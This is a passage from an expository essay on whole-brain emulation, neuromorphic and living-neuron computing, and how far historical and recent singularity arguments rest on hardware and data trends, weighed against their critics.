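2. Translate the images into a model. Software traces each neuron from slice to slice, finds its synapses and estimates how the cell behaves.
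3. Run the model on a computer, connected to a simulated body or a robot.

The plan requires knowing only the brain's parts, their connections and the rules by which each part changes from moment to moment. Nobody has to understand how these produce intelligence. Similarly, a program can imitate an old games console without containing any information about the games.

But copying a brain does require what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, a level of detail below which finer details don't affect behaviour. If simple models of neurons are good enough, a large data centre could run the copy. If the behaviour of individual molecules matters, the computation may never be practical. Nobody knows yet which level of detail a copy would need.

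An emulation has to produce its behavior through the same internal processes as the original brain. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) gives the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model could imitate the writer's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it would probably make something up. An emulation of the writer's brain would contain the memory itself.

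### What a wiring map leaves out

A connectome is a map of neurons and their synapses. It shows which cells connect, but not how strongly or how fast they respond. Suppose a neuron fires when its voltage has risen by 12 millivolts, and a neighbour sends it a signal every 10 milliseconds. Each signal raises the voltage, which then falls back.

| Rise per signal | Time for half the voltage to leak away | Result |
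|---|---|---|
| 5 millivolts | 10 milliseconds | Never fires |
| 5 millivolts | 20 milliseconds | Fires on the fourth signal |
| 7 millivolts | 10 milliseconds | Fires on the third signal |

All three neurons could look the same on the map. Their differences depend largely on molecules in the cells and their synapses, and nearly all of today's maps are made with electron microscopes, which show little about those molecules.

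Researchers can estimate the missing values by recording neurons in a living animal, but Zanichelli and colleagues report that nobody has recorded more than 90% of any animal's neurons at once. This is one reason the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons, still has no faithful emulation 40 years after scientists published its connectome. *Building Brains on a Computer* (Schons, 2026) reports that the best recordings capture about half of the neurons in a worm held still and less than a third in one free to crawl.

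Synapses also change with experience. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, a 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, argues that a model with fixed synapses might behave plausibly for seconds or minutes but couldn't form new memories. An emulated scientist who couldn't learn would be of little use for research. The rules for how synapses change are hard to measure because the methods that show single synapses in detail destroy the tissue, so researchers can't look at the same synapse again later.

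### From worms to mice

The table shows how far mapping has come. The worm figures cover its whole nervous system.

| Animal | Neurons | Most complete map |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans* worm | 302 | Complete (1986) |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | Complete brain (2024) |
| Mouse | 70 million | One cubic millimetre of cortex, with about 120,000 neurons and 523 million synapses (2025) |
| Human | 86 billion | About one cubic millimetre of cortex, mostly unchecked (2024) |

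The mouse sample is about 0.2% of a mouse brain, and the human sample is about 0.00007% of a human brain. People had fully checked only 104 of the roughly 16,000 neurons in the human sample. The software that traces neurons sometimes splits one cell into pieces or merges two cells, and a person has to find the mistakes. According to Schons, this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but can take more than 40 hours for a mouse neuron, which is larger and has more branches.

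Fly maps now extend beyond the brain to the nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. Janelia Research Campus' *Male CNS Connectome* covers both in a male fly. Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system* gives the total as more than 166,000 neurons.

### A fly brain in a simulated body

In 2024, Philip Shiu and colleagues built a working model from the fly connectome, using simple neurons like those in the example above. When they switched on the sugar-sensing neurons, activity spread to the neurons that control feeding, in a pattern that matched recordings from real flies reasonably well. This is good evidence that wiring alone can predict some simple behaviour. However, most of the model's neurons were inactive during the test, and the model couldn't learn.

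Eon Systems, a company in San Francisco where Shiu now works, connected this model to a simulated body in March 2026. The company's *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) describes a loop that repeats every 15 milliseconds. Events in the virtual world activate sensory neurons, the brain model updates, a few of its outputs steer the body, and the body's movement changes what the fly senses next. In Eon's video, the fly walks towards food, stops to clean dust off its antennae, and eats.

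The company Eon went well beyond the evidence when it announced that it had "uploaded" a fly. A real fly has more than 1,000 neurons that carry commands from brain to body, and Eon used only a handful. Its engineers chose by hand how strongly each one affected the body, and separate programs trained to imitate real flies controlled the legs. The visual system had almost no influence on what Eon's fly did.

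Getting a simulated fly to walk proves little about whether its model reproduces a fly's brain. Bing Wen Brunton's team at the University of Washington connected a worm's connectome to a simulated fly body and used reinforcement learning to train the combination to walk. The training succeeded even though worms have no legs, according to The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models*. A fairer test of a fly model would compare it with a randomly wired network given the same training. If both walked equally well, the fly's wiring would have contributed nothing. Shiu accepts that Eon's model isn't a full copy of a fly.

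More demonstrations followed in September, when programmers used the male fly map to play video games. Mineault (2026) examined several in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* and found that most didn't include a full loop from sensation to movement. For example, the model that played the rhythm game Beat Saber had been trained heavily on one song, couldn't play others, and made little use of its visual input.

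### What would a human brain take?

We can estimate what scanning a human brain would require by scaling up from present methods. The brain's volume is 1.2 million cubic millimetres. Each cubic millimetre contains 10^15 cubes 10 nanometres wide, which makes a petabyte of images at one byte per cube. Schons cites a 2023 Wellcome Trust estimate that scanning a mouse brain would take 20 electron microscopes about five years, or 100 microscope-years. A human brain is about 2,400 times larger.

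| Requirement | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Storage | 1.2 million mm³ × 1 petabyte | 1.2 × 10^21 bytes |
| Scanning | 2,400 × 100 microscope-years | 240,000 microscope-years |
| Checking by hand | 86 billion neurons × 3.5 hours | 300 billion hours |
| Cost at today's price for small animals | 86 billion neurons × $100 | $8.6 trillion |

The images would fill about 50 million large hard drives, though Zanichelli and colleagues estimate roughly twice as much storage. The checking would take 150 million people a year of full-time work. The cost estimate is too low because it uses $100 per neuron, the price for animals such as flies. For rodents, checking alone costs about $1,000 per neuron. At that rate, the total for a human brain would be $86 trillion, most of what the world economy produces in a year.

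These costs are falling quickly. The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron. Google's PATHFINDER, an AI program that recognises what real neurons look like, has cut human checking about 80-fold. Expansion microscopy swells tissue up to about 20 times its normal size, so researchers can trace neurons with ordinary light microscopes. It can also label molecules that electron microscopes miss. The LessWrong memo estimates that an optimised version of this technique could scan a human brain in about 16,000 microscope-years. Schons extrapolates that the first human map would cost about $100 billion, or a little over a dollar per neuron, if software takes over nearly all the checking.

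Computing power is a smaller obstacle. The memo's central estimate is that one human emulation running at normal speed would need about 20,000 H100 chips, mainly for their memory. The largest known AI data centre, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, could run about 75. In 2024, researchers at Fudan University in China simulated 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has, on 14,000 graphics processors at 1/120 of normal speed. The simulation wasn't a copy of a human brain, because the researchers had to guess the wiring from a brain scan far too coarse to show single cells, and they gave each neuron only a fifth to a tenth of its real number of synapses.

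Neural activity is the hardest part to obtain. Microscopes can record about a million neurons at once in a mouse, around 1% of its brain, and nobody expects to record a whole human brain cell by cell in the foreseeable future, so researchers would have to infer how each neuron behaves from its shape and molecules. Zanichelli and colleagues want to develop this method in flies and fish, where they can check the predictions against recordings. The method may not work well enough, and researchers might discover a large error only after the scan had destroyed the brain.

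### Chips that work with spikes

Engineers can also borrow some of the brain's methods without copying a particular brain. In a spiking neural network, units communicate through brief pulses, as neurons do, and stay silent the rest of the time. Neuromorphic chips, such as IBM's TrueNorth and Intel's Loihi, are designed to run such networks. Their main attraction is energy efficiency. *Synthetic Biological Intelligence* (Schottlender, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reports that the human brain uses about 20 watts, while the supercomputer El Capitan uses 29.6 million.

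A silent unit uses almost no energy, so a spiking network saves energy when few units fire. Peter Blouw and colleagues measured the savings in 2018 with a program that detects a spoken phrase. The Loihi chip used about a hundred times less energy per decision than a graphics processor, and about five times less than a chip made for small devices. But each chip handled one recording at a time, and graphics processors are far more efficient when they process many requests together, as AI companies do.

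The advantage shrinks because spikes are a slow way to send a number. Over seven time steps, a unit can fire from zero to seven times, giving eight possible values. An ordinary network can send the same information in one step as a three-bit number. *The Enduring Dominance of Deep Neural Networks* (Ishikawa, 2025) cites an analysis by Yan and colleagues that compared the two on equal terms, including the energy needed to move data. The spiking network used less energy only if it ran for few time steps and its units fired less than 6.4% of the time.

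Spiking networks are also harder to train. Gradient descent needs a slope to follow, and a unit that either fires or doesn't has none, so engineers have to use approximations. The training program must also keep track of every time step, which takes more memory and computation. Many developers avoid these problems by training an ordinary network and then converting it to a spiking one, which may run more efficiently.

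Ishikawa adds that spiking networks struggle to connect distant words in a text, which transformers do well. This may be partly because spiking networks have received much less research. Even so, a company that switched to them would give up years of progress in software and chips for an uncertain saving. Neuromorphic chips are most promising in sensors and other small devices that mostly wait for something to happen. If the chips ever became efficient enough for large models, they would make AI cheaper but would not be a separate route to superintelligence.

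### Computing with living neurons

Some researchers use real neurons instead of imitating them. They grow the cells on a grid of electrodes that stimulates them and records their responses. A computer turns each response into an action and feeds the result back to the cells. In 2022, Brett Kagan and colleagues at the company Cortical Labs used this method to teach about 800,000 human or mouse neurons to play a simplified version of Pong. The cells received a predictable signal when they hit the ball and random noise when they missed, and they improved within five minutes. Their rallies were still short, and an artificial neural network had already played Pong better than expert humans in 2013.

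In another experiment in 2023, Feng Guo and colleagues played recordings of vowels to a small ball of human brain tissue. A conventional program read the tissue's activity to identify which of eight people was speaking, and it was right 78% of the time. Because the program did part of the identification, this result is weaker evidence about what the tissue learned.

Companies now sell or rent such systems, including Cortical Labs' CL-1. They are useful for testing drugs and studying how neurons learn, but they have serious drawbacks as computers. The cells need a constant supply of nutrients and eventually die. Nobody can copy what one culture has learned into another, whereas an AI company can copy a trained model to thousands of chips in minutes.

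### Before advanced AI, or with its help?

Neuromorphic chips and neuron cultures already exist, but neither is close to matching ordinary AI. Emulating a human brain is probably decades away without much better AI. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, simulated 100,000 possible futures, assuming that emulation would arrive once computing, scanning and neuroscience were all ready. Of the futures that achieved emulation, half did so before 2064 and only 2.4% before 2040. Sandberg warned that the inputs were personal guesses. Computing was the last obstacle in 56% of cases, but Schons now thinks the main problem is getting enough biological data.

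Schons forecasts a convincing mouse emulation in the 2030s, for about $1 billion, and a human one by the late 2040s, for tens of billions. The human emulation could come 20 to 50 years later than that, and Schons assumes success with a smaller animal first. The result would probably be a generic human brain assembled from many people's data, without any one person's memories.

Experts on digital minds also expect AI to come first. Caviola and Saad (2025), in *Futures with Digital Minds*, surveyed 67 people about computer systems capable of subjective experience. Respondents considered brain simulations the most likely to be conscious in principle, but thought the first conscious system would probably come from machine learning. This is only indirect evidence about when either technology will arrive, because a slow or incomplete emulation might not count as conscious, and a very capable AI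 might not either.

Most forecasts for AGI are earlier than those for brain emulation. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that prediction markets and models based on computing trends point to the 2030s. The latest large survey of AI researchers it cites gives a median of 2047, but the respondents answered in 2023, before most of the progress described in earlier sections. Emulation would therefore come first only if AI took longer than most forecasters expect and brain research went unusually well.

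Advanced AI could then speed up emulation by checking the maps and designing better experiments, but neurons would still take months to mature in a dish, and preparing a brain for scanning would still take weeks. Researchers would also want to test the whole process on mice before destroying a human brain. The LessWrong memo estimates that all this would take at least six months after AGI, and more realistically over a year. It also estimates that all the world's AI chips at the end of 2025 could have run only about 900 emulations at normal speed, while the memory shipped through 2027 could support tens of millions of AI agents.

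## How far do arguments for a singularity depend on hardware and data trends?

People who argue for a singularity usually claim that machines will reach human-level intelligence by some date and that intelligence will then explode. A trend, such as the falling price of computing, can support the first claim. The second needs the further premise that each improvement in AI makes the next one come at least as quickly.

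### Good's argument contains no trend

I. J. Good's 1965 argument needs one premise about the future, that people will build a machine better than any human at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. Each machine would then design a better one, leading to an intelligence explosion. The argument has no premise about the price of computing or the supply of data. Its weak point is the step from better machines to an explosion, which doesn't follow if the improvements keep getting smaller.

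Good had separate reasons for thinking that people could build the first machine. Good (1962) argued that the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's intelligence would cost many times more, but a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more again, and people could then educate it. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) guessed that the first such machine would probably use "vast artificial neural circuitry", which now looks like a good guess. He also thought the machine would more likely than not be built in the twentieth century, which was wrong. His argument about feedback doesn't depend on a date, so the mistake doesn't weaken it.

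### Vinge and Bostrom get a date from chips

In 1993, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He based this forecast mainly on the progress of computer hardware. His claim that a runaway increase in intelligence would follow is a separate step in the argument, which he took from Good.

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, gave the hardware argument in more detail:

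1. The human brain does the equivalent of 10^14 to 10^17 operations a second.
2. The fastest supercomputer did 1.5 × 10^12 in December 1997, and speeds double every 12 to 18 months. (This premise is the trend.)
3. Supercomputers will therefore reach the lower figure between 2004 and 2008, and the upper one between 2015 and 2024.
4. By about 2012, neuroscientists will know enough about how the brain learns for programmers to imitate it.
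5. Once AI reaches human level, it will help to build better AI. (This premise is the feedback.)

The upper figure in premise 1 comes from multiplying 10^11 neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals a second and 5 bits per signal. The lower figure comes from the roboticist Hans Moravec, who compared the retina with a computer program that detects edges in images, then scaled the result up to the whole brain. Bostrom called premise 4 a "wild guess". He later added that he had argued only the case in favour, and that he put the chance of superintelligence by 2033 below 50%.

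Bostrom also noticed that a hardware trend could produce Vinge's weak form of superintelligence without any feedback. If somebody built a human-level AI and chips kept doubling in speed every 18 months, the same program would run about a thousand times faster after 15 years.

### Kurzweil turns the trend into a law

Other authors borrowed Moore's law, but Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, tried to explain why computing improves at all. His argument runs roughly as follows:

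1. Technology evolves, and each generation of tools helps people to make the next, so it improves exponentially.
2. As a technology becomes more useful, people spend more on it, so the growth rate itself rises.
3. When one method reaches its limit, another takes over.
4. Growth in computing will therefore continue, and speed up, for the rest of the century.

Kurzweil's main evidence was a chart of 49 calculators and computers. Calculations per second per dollar doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years from 1950 to 1966, and about every year by 2001. Moore's law covers only integrated circuits, the fifth technology in the series, after electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes and separate transistors. Kurzweil extended the curve to predict that $1,000 would buy the computing power of one human brain around 2023, and of all human brains around 2049.

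Kurzweil is better known for two other dates, recorded in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025). He expects AI to match people at every kind of task by 2029. He also expects that by 2045 people will have multiplied their effective intelligence a billionfold by merging with AI, a change he calls the Singularity.

The trend and the feedback are hard to separate in this argument, because Kurzweil offers the feedback as the cause of the trend. But the feedback behind his chart depended on engineers, who used computers to design better computers. The chart doesn't show how much stronger the feedback would become if machines replaced those engineers. Kurzweil also accepted that enough hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition" for human-level AI. He expected the software to come from scanning brains.

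### Chalmers relies on methods that can be improved

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, thought hardware trends were a poor guide, because the bottleneck in AI was finding the right algorithms. He replaced the trend with three premises, each of which holds unless something like a war or a deliberate ban gets in the way:

1. Within centuries, there will be AI as intelligent as an average person.
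2. Within decades of that, there will be AI more intelligent than any person.
3. Within decades of that, there will be AI as far beyond the cleverest person as that person is beyond a mouse.

For premise 1, he argued that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who can plan, should be able to produce it faster. Premise 2 depends on what he calls an extendible method, one that its users can easily improve to get more intelligent systems. Having children produces human-level intelligence, but parents can't make a cleverer child by doing it better. Copying a brain isn't extendible either, since a more accurate copy is no cleverer. Machine learning does seem extendible, because developers can improve the learning program or train it for longer.

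Premise 3 depends on what Chalmers calls a proportionality thesis, that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If every generation is 10% more intelligent than the last, the fiftieth is 117 times as intelligent as the starting point. If the gains instead halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the total gain never exceeds about 21%, however many generations there are. Chalmers considered diminishing returns perhaps the most serious structural obstacle. He answered that small differences in design ability seem to have large effects among humans, citing Turing, who helped to invent the computer. This example is only suggestive, because it compares what one exceptional person achieved with what most people never attempted.

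Trends play a minor part in Chalmers's argument. They support the ideas that a better program soon follows each new one and that AI would run on ever faster hardware. If chips had stopped improving in 2010, he would have had to allow more time, but he could have kept most of the argument.

### Multiplying the growth rates

Recent writers again argue from trends, but not only trends in hardware. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the best-known version of the argument in 2024 in *From GPT-4 to AGI*, the first chapter of his *Situational Awareness*. He estimated that training compute and algorithmic efficiency were each growing by half an order of magnitude a year. To these he added "unhobbling", or removing obvious handicaps, for example by giving a model tools or letting it reason before it answers. He compared GPT-2 to a preschooler and GPT-4 to a clever high-school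 student. The two models were 4.5 to 6 orders of magnitude apart in effective compute. He expected an increase of about five more orders of magnitude by the end of 2027, and concluded that AI able to do an AI researcher's job by then was "strikingly plausible".

This argument depends heavily on the comparison with schoolchildren. The trends give a projection of how much effective compute developers will have, but a person has to judge what capabilities another five orders of magnitude will produce.

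Genewein and colleagues assume that effective compute grows tenfold each year. They multiply annual growth in hardware (1.5), investment (2.5) and algorithms (3) to get 11.25, then round down. At the tenfold rate, effective compute would grow by a factor of ten billion in ten years. They point out that for every AI running today, there could then be more copies than there are people. The table removes the three factors in turn, using the unrounded rates.

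| What continues | Growth per year | Growth in ten years | Years to reach ten billion times |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 11.25× | 32 billion | 9.5 |
| No better hardware | 7.5× | 560 million | 11.4 |
| No growth in investment | 4.5× | 3.4 million | 15.3 |
| No better algorithms | 3.75× | 550,000 | 17.4 |
| Better hardware only | 1.5× | 58 | 57 |

Vinge and Kurzweil started from the trend of improving hardware, but that trend now matters least. If hardware stopped improving, the ten-billionfold increase would come only about two years later, while hardware improvements alone would not produce it until the 2080s.

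Investment growth is the factor least likely to continue. Spending on AI computing is close to $1 trillion in 2026, and if it kept growing 2.5-fold a year, it would match today's world economy in a little over five years. Losing this growth might also slow progress more than the table suggests, because some algorithmic gains appear only as training runs get larger. If the algorithmic factor fell from 3 to 2 when investment stopped growing, reaching ten billion would take 21 years instead of 15.

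Aschenbrenner also expects the trends behind his forecast to slow. He thinks spending will approach a practical limit at about $1 trillion for one cluster of chips, after which it could grow only as fast as the economy. He also expects gains from specialised chips and lower-precision arithmetic to run out. He therefore thinks effective compute for AI will grow by roughly ten orders of magnitude this decade, and that progress will then become a "slow slog".

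This is a good reason to expect AGI either soon or much later. Suppose AGI needs between 0 and 20 more orders of magnitude, with every value equally likely. A decade that covers ten orders of magnitude would have a 50% chance of reaching AGI. A decade at the old pace of Moore's law, which Aschenbrenner estimates covered 1 to 1.5, would have a 5% to 7.5% chance.

### Data enters late, mostly as a limit

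The early authors hardly considered data. Good wanted to educate his machine but didn't consider how much teaching it would need. Bostrom writes that a rich flow of sensory input is "easily provided even with present technology", using cameras, microphones and touch sensors. Chalmers mentions that a learning program would need exposure to "the right sort of environment".

Kurzweil came closest to foreseeing the role of data. He predicted that computers would learn to read during the 2010s and then go through all the world's literature. Language models instead learned to read by going through an enormous amount of text. He also charted the growth of the internet, which later supplied that text, but only as another example of exponential growth.

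The scaling laws of 2020 and 2022 made data an explicit part of the argument, and by 2024 people were already worried about a shortage. Aschenbrenner noted that Meta's Llama 3 had trained on more than 15 trillion tokens, while a large public collection of web pages held about 30 trillion after simple deduplication. He thought there was "a very real chance things stall out", though he expected developers to find a way around the shortage.

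Data growth isn't one of the factors that Genewein and colleagues multiply. Better data can still raise the total, but this counts as a gain in algorithmic efficiency because the model learns more from the same compute.

The early hardware comparisons were too optimistic because they left out data. A computer that matches the brain's speed can run a brain-like program, but the program must first be trained. At 10^14 operations a second, Bostrom's lower estimate of the brain's speed, training Chinchilla would have taken about 187 years. At his upper estimate, it would have taken 68 days. The lower estimate could have been enough only for a program that learned from as little experience as a child does, and nobody has written one.

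### A trend gives a date, and feedback gives an explosion

Suppose effective compute does grow ten billion times in a decade and a developer uses all the growth for one training run. By the Chinchilla formula, that would remove about 98% of the error that training can remove from a model like Chinchilla. The model would then predict text almost as well as possible, and more compute would barely improve its predictions. So exponential growth in an input can produce gains that level off.

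Genewein and colleagues say that exponential growth in compute will produce only linear growth in ability if each new step in ability takes a multiple of the previous compute, and exponential growth if ability is proportional to compute. Only recursive improvement would give the still faster growth that leads to a singularity in the mathematical sense.

Trends alone could still change the world a great deal. Even without growth in investment, Genewein and colleagues expect the cost of running a given AI task to fall at least fourfold a year. At that rate, a task that needs $1 billion of computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years and just under $1,000 in ten. They call the result "Cognitive Industrialization", and it would happen even if the best models never improved.

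In one argument for a singularity, the hardware trend is part of the feedback loop. Chalmers calls it the speed explosion and traces it to Ray Solomonoff, an AI researcher who described it in 1985. It assumes that computing speed doubles after every two years of researchers' work, and that AI programs take over the research. The first doubling takes two years. The programs then work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, then six months, then three, and infinitely many doublings fit into four years.

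The trend is flawed evidence because it measures progress over time without accounting for the research effort behind it. Chip speeds doubled every two years, but the number of researchers kept rising, so each doubling took more work. A 2020 study by the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

That weakens the argument less than it seems to. An 18-fold increase in the work per doubling over about 43 years means that each two-year doubling took roughly 14% more work than the one before. If each doubling also made the researchers twice as fast, the doublings would take 2 years, then 1.14, then 0.65, and an unlimited number of them would fit into 4.7 years. The real obstacle is that chip makers have to build factories and run experiments, and faster thinking by the designers wouldn't speed those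 up. We can't estimate from the trend in chips how much those delays would matter, because people have never thought so fast that factories were the main limit on progress.

### How the hardware predictions turned out

Bostrom's hardware forecast was accurate. IBM's Blue Gene/L passed his lower estimate by 2005, reaching 2.6 × 10^14 operations a second. Supercomputers passed the upper one in 2016 by theoretical speed and in 2018 by measured speed, both well within his forecast window. Human-level AI didn't arrive either time. In a postscript of October 2005, Bostrom noted that no dramatic breakthrough in general AI seemed to have occurred.

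Kurzweil's forecast for supercomputers was close, but his forecast for the price of computing was far off. He expected supercomputers to match his estimate of the brain's computing power, 2 × 10^16 calculations a second, by 2010, and they did so in 2012 or 2013. He expected $1,000 to buy the same power around 2023. At the price of Nvidia's H100 chip, $1,000 bought about 3 × 10^13 calculations a second, nearly 700 times less. Consumer graphics cards offered more computing per dollar but still fell short by a factor of about 100. At the long-run rate of improvement, 32% a year, AI chips like the H100 would reach his $1,000 target around 2045.

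Kurzweil wrongly predicted that growth in computing per dollar would keep speeding up. He expected computing per dollar to be doubling in less than a year by now, but since the early 2010s it has doubled about every two and a half years. He correctly predicted that rising spending would add to the gains from better machines, but he didn't expect spending to account for most of the growth in computing power.

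Kurzweil's wider record is mixed. In *Accelerating Intelligence*, he predicted that by 2009 computers would "disappear" and that glasses and contact lenses would write images directly onto people's retinas. He also predicted fast wireless internet everywhere, which was roughly right but a few years early. In 2010 he reviewed 147 of his predictions for 2009 and counted 86% as correct or essentially correct. Volunteers organised by the researcher Stuart Armstrong judged roughly 40% of his predictions for 2009 to be true or mostly true, and only about a quarter of those for 2019. Many of the predictions were vague, which makes both scores possible.

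Aschenbrenner's forecast runs to the end of 2027. Training compute has kept up with his trend so far. Grok 4, released in 2025, took 12 to 60 times as much compute as he estimated for GPT-4. His trend of half an order of magnitude a year would have given about 14 times. He also said, a few months before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, that letting models think for longer would be a large and fairly easy gain. But AI can't yet do a researcher's whole job, since people still do most of the high-level planning.

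### Would a correct date prove the reasoning right?

Kurzweil's prediction of AGI in 2029 no longer looks outlandish. If AGI did arrive that year, many people would say he had been right all along, which would be partly true.

His detailed account has already failed. He expected hardware to be cheap and software to be copied from the brain with the help of microscopic robots. The most capable systems of 2026 instead run on very expensive hardware and learned mostly from text. Even if the date he predicted proves right, his account won't explain why.

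A looser version of his reasoning has held up better. On this version, AI would stay weak until computing power approached the brain's, and then somebody would be likely to find methods that used it. Supercomputers reached Bostrom's upper estimate of the brain's computing power around 2017, the year the transformer appeared. This is only one coincidence, but sceptics who thought computing power was irrelevant wouldn't have expected it.

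Some predicted dates have already passed. Chalmers lists several, including Good's prediction of an ultraintelligent machine by 2000 and the writer Eliezer Yudkowsky's prediction of a singularity by 2021, which Yudkowsky later disowned. If ten people spread their guesses evenly over a century, one of them will be within five years of the right date, whenever in that century it falls. Sarma and colleagues think that trends in compute are informative, but that too few AGI forecasts have reached their predicted dates for anyone to check which methods work.

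### S-curves and selected data

The physicist Theodore Modis, who forecasts with growth curves, objected in 2006 that nothing in nature grows exponentially for ever. He argued that apparently exponential growth is the early part of an S-curve, which later flattens. Early data isn't enough to tell the two apart. For example, an S-curve that starts at 1, at first doubles every year, and levels off at 1,000 reaches 31 after five years, while a true exponential reaches 32. After ten years, the S-curve reaches 506 and the exponential 1,024.

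Kurzweil had already answered that each method follows an S-curve, but a new method takes over when the old one flattens. This has happened since he wrote. The speed of a single processor core levelled off in the mid-2000s, mainly because faster cores got too hot, and chip makers moved to many cores working in parallel. Vinge had imagined hardware levelling off at about that time, but because the designs would be too complex for people to cope with. He thought that no machine would then ever "wake up".

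A series of S-curves does eventually form one large S-curve, as Modis could reply, but this rules out only infinite growth, which Kurzweil doesn't predict. The case for superintelligence depends on how high that curve rises before it levels off. Chalmers thinks it would be surprising if evolution had recently happened to stop just short of the greatest intelligence physically possible, and nothing in Modis's argument suggests that it did.

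Other critics say that Kurzweil picks data to fit his curve. The charge is strongest against another of his charts, in which the time between major events shrinks towards zero, from the origin of life to the personal computer. People remember more about recent history, so they list more events from it. Kurzweil replied by combining 15 lists of milestones from other sources, such as the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*. That shows that he didn't invent the pattern, but the lists could all share a bias towards recent events. The Economist mocked this kind of reasoning in 2006 by extrapolating the number of blades on a razor to infinity.

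The chart of 49 computers is better evidence, since speed and price are measurable, but Kurzweil chose famous machines. A 2007 study by the economist William Nordhaus traced computing from manual calculation onwards and found a sharp break around the Second World War, with much faster progress afterwards. Rapid growth in computing is therefore real, whichever machines Kurzweil selected, but the smooth acceleration across the whole century that his law requires is much more doubtful.

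### Complexity, economics and harder ideas

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in 2011 that a "complexity brake" would keep a singularity from happening by 2045. They said that the more scientists learn about something like the brain, the more special cases they find, so further progress gets harder. Kurzweil replied that the brain's design must be fairly simple, because the part of the genome that describes it would compress to about 25 million bytes.

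The complexity brake is a good argument against copying brains soon, but a weak one against AI. Allen has been right about neuroscience so far, since nobody has faithfully emulated even a worm. But AI developers avoided having to understand the brain by training networks, which they don't understand in detail either.

Nordhaus tested the idea of a singularity against economic data in a paper first published in 2015. He mainly asked whether computing can replace other inputs, such as labour. Suppose the price of computing halves. If companies then buy three times as much, their spending on computing rises by half, and the fastest-improving part of the economy becomes a larger share of the whole. Overall growth can then keep accelerating. If they buy only one and a half times as much, their spending on computing falls by a quarter, and slower parts of the economy hold growth back. Most of his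 tests showed no sign of an approaching singularity. A few indicators were moving towards one, but so slowly that they would take around a century or more to reach the threshold for one.

The tests are good evidence that ordinary computers weren't causing an explosion. They are weaker evidence about AI, because their data predate the current boom and because a capable enough AI could replace an accountant, whereas a spreadsheet only helps one. Spending on AI computing has since grown far faster than the economy, which is the kind of change Nordhaus was looking for. But this spending is an investment made in the hope of later growth, and meeting his tests would also require evidence of that growth.

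The most direct challenge to the feedback premise is *Against the Singularity Hypothesis*, a 2024 paper by the philosopher David Thorstad. He argues that the claim that rapid growth will continue over many generations of AI is extraordinary and needs strong evidence. He doubts it because ideas become harder to find, research runs into bottlenecks, and physical limits constrain growth. Ability also often improves only linearly while computing power grows exponentially, as it has for chess programs.

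The point about chess is weaker than it looks because it depends on the rating scale. Under the standard system, a player who gains 400 rating points can expect to score ten times as many game points as a former equal. A linear rise in ratings therefore means an exponential rise in the ratio of the player's score to that opponent's. Chalmers had warned that any measure of intelligence that explodes can be rescaled into one that doesn't. The important question is whether the gain makes the next improvement in AI easier, which can't be determined from a rating.

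Thorstad's demand for evidence is harder to answer. Bostrom, Chalmers and Good gave reasons to expect feedback but did not measure its strength. The growth rates that Aschenbrenner and Genewein and colleagues use can't measure it either, because people did nearly all the research behind them. The best evidence now comes from AI companies that are automating their own research, but the estimates are still too uncertain to show whether each improvement makes the next one come faster.
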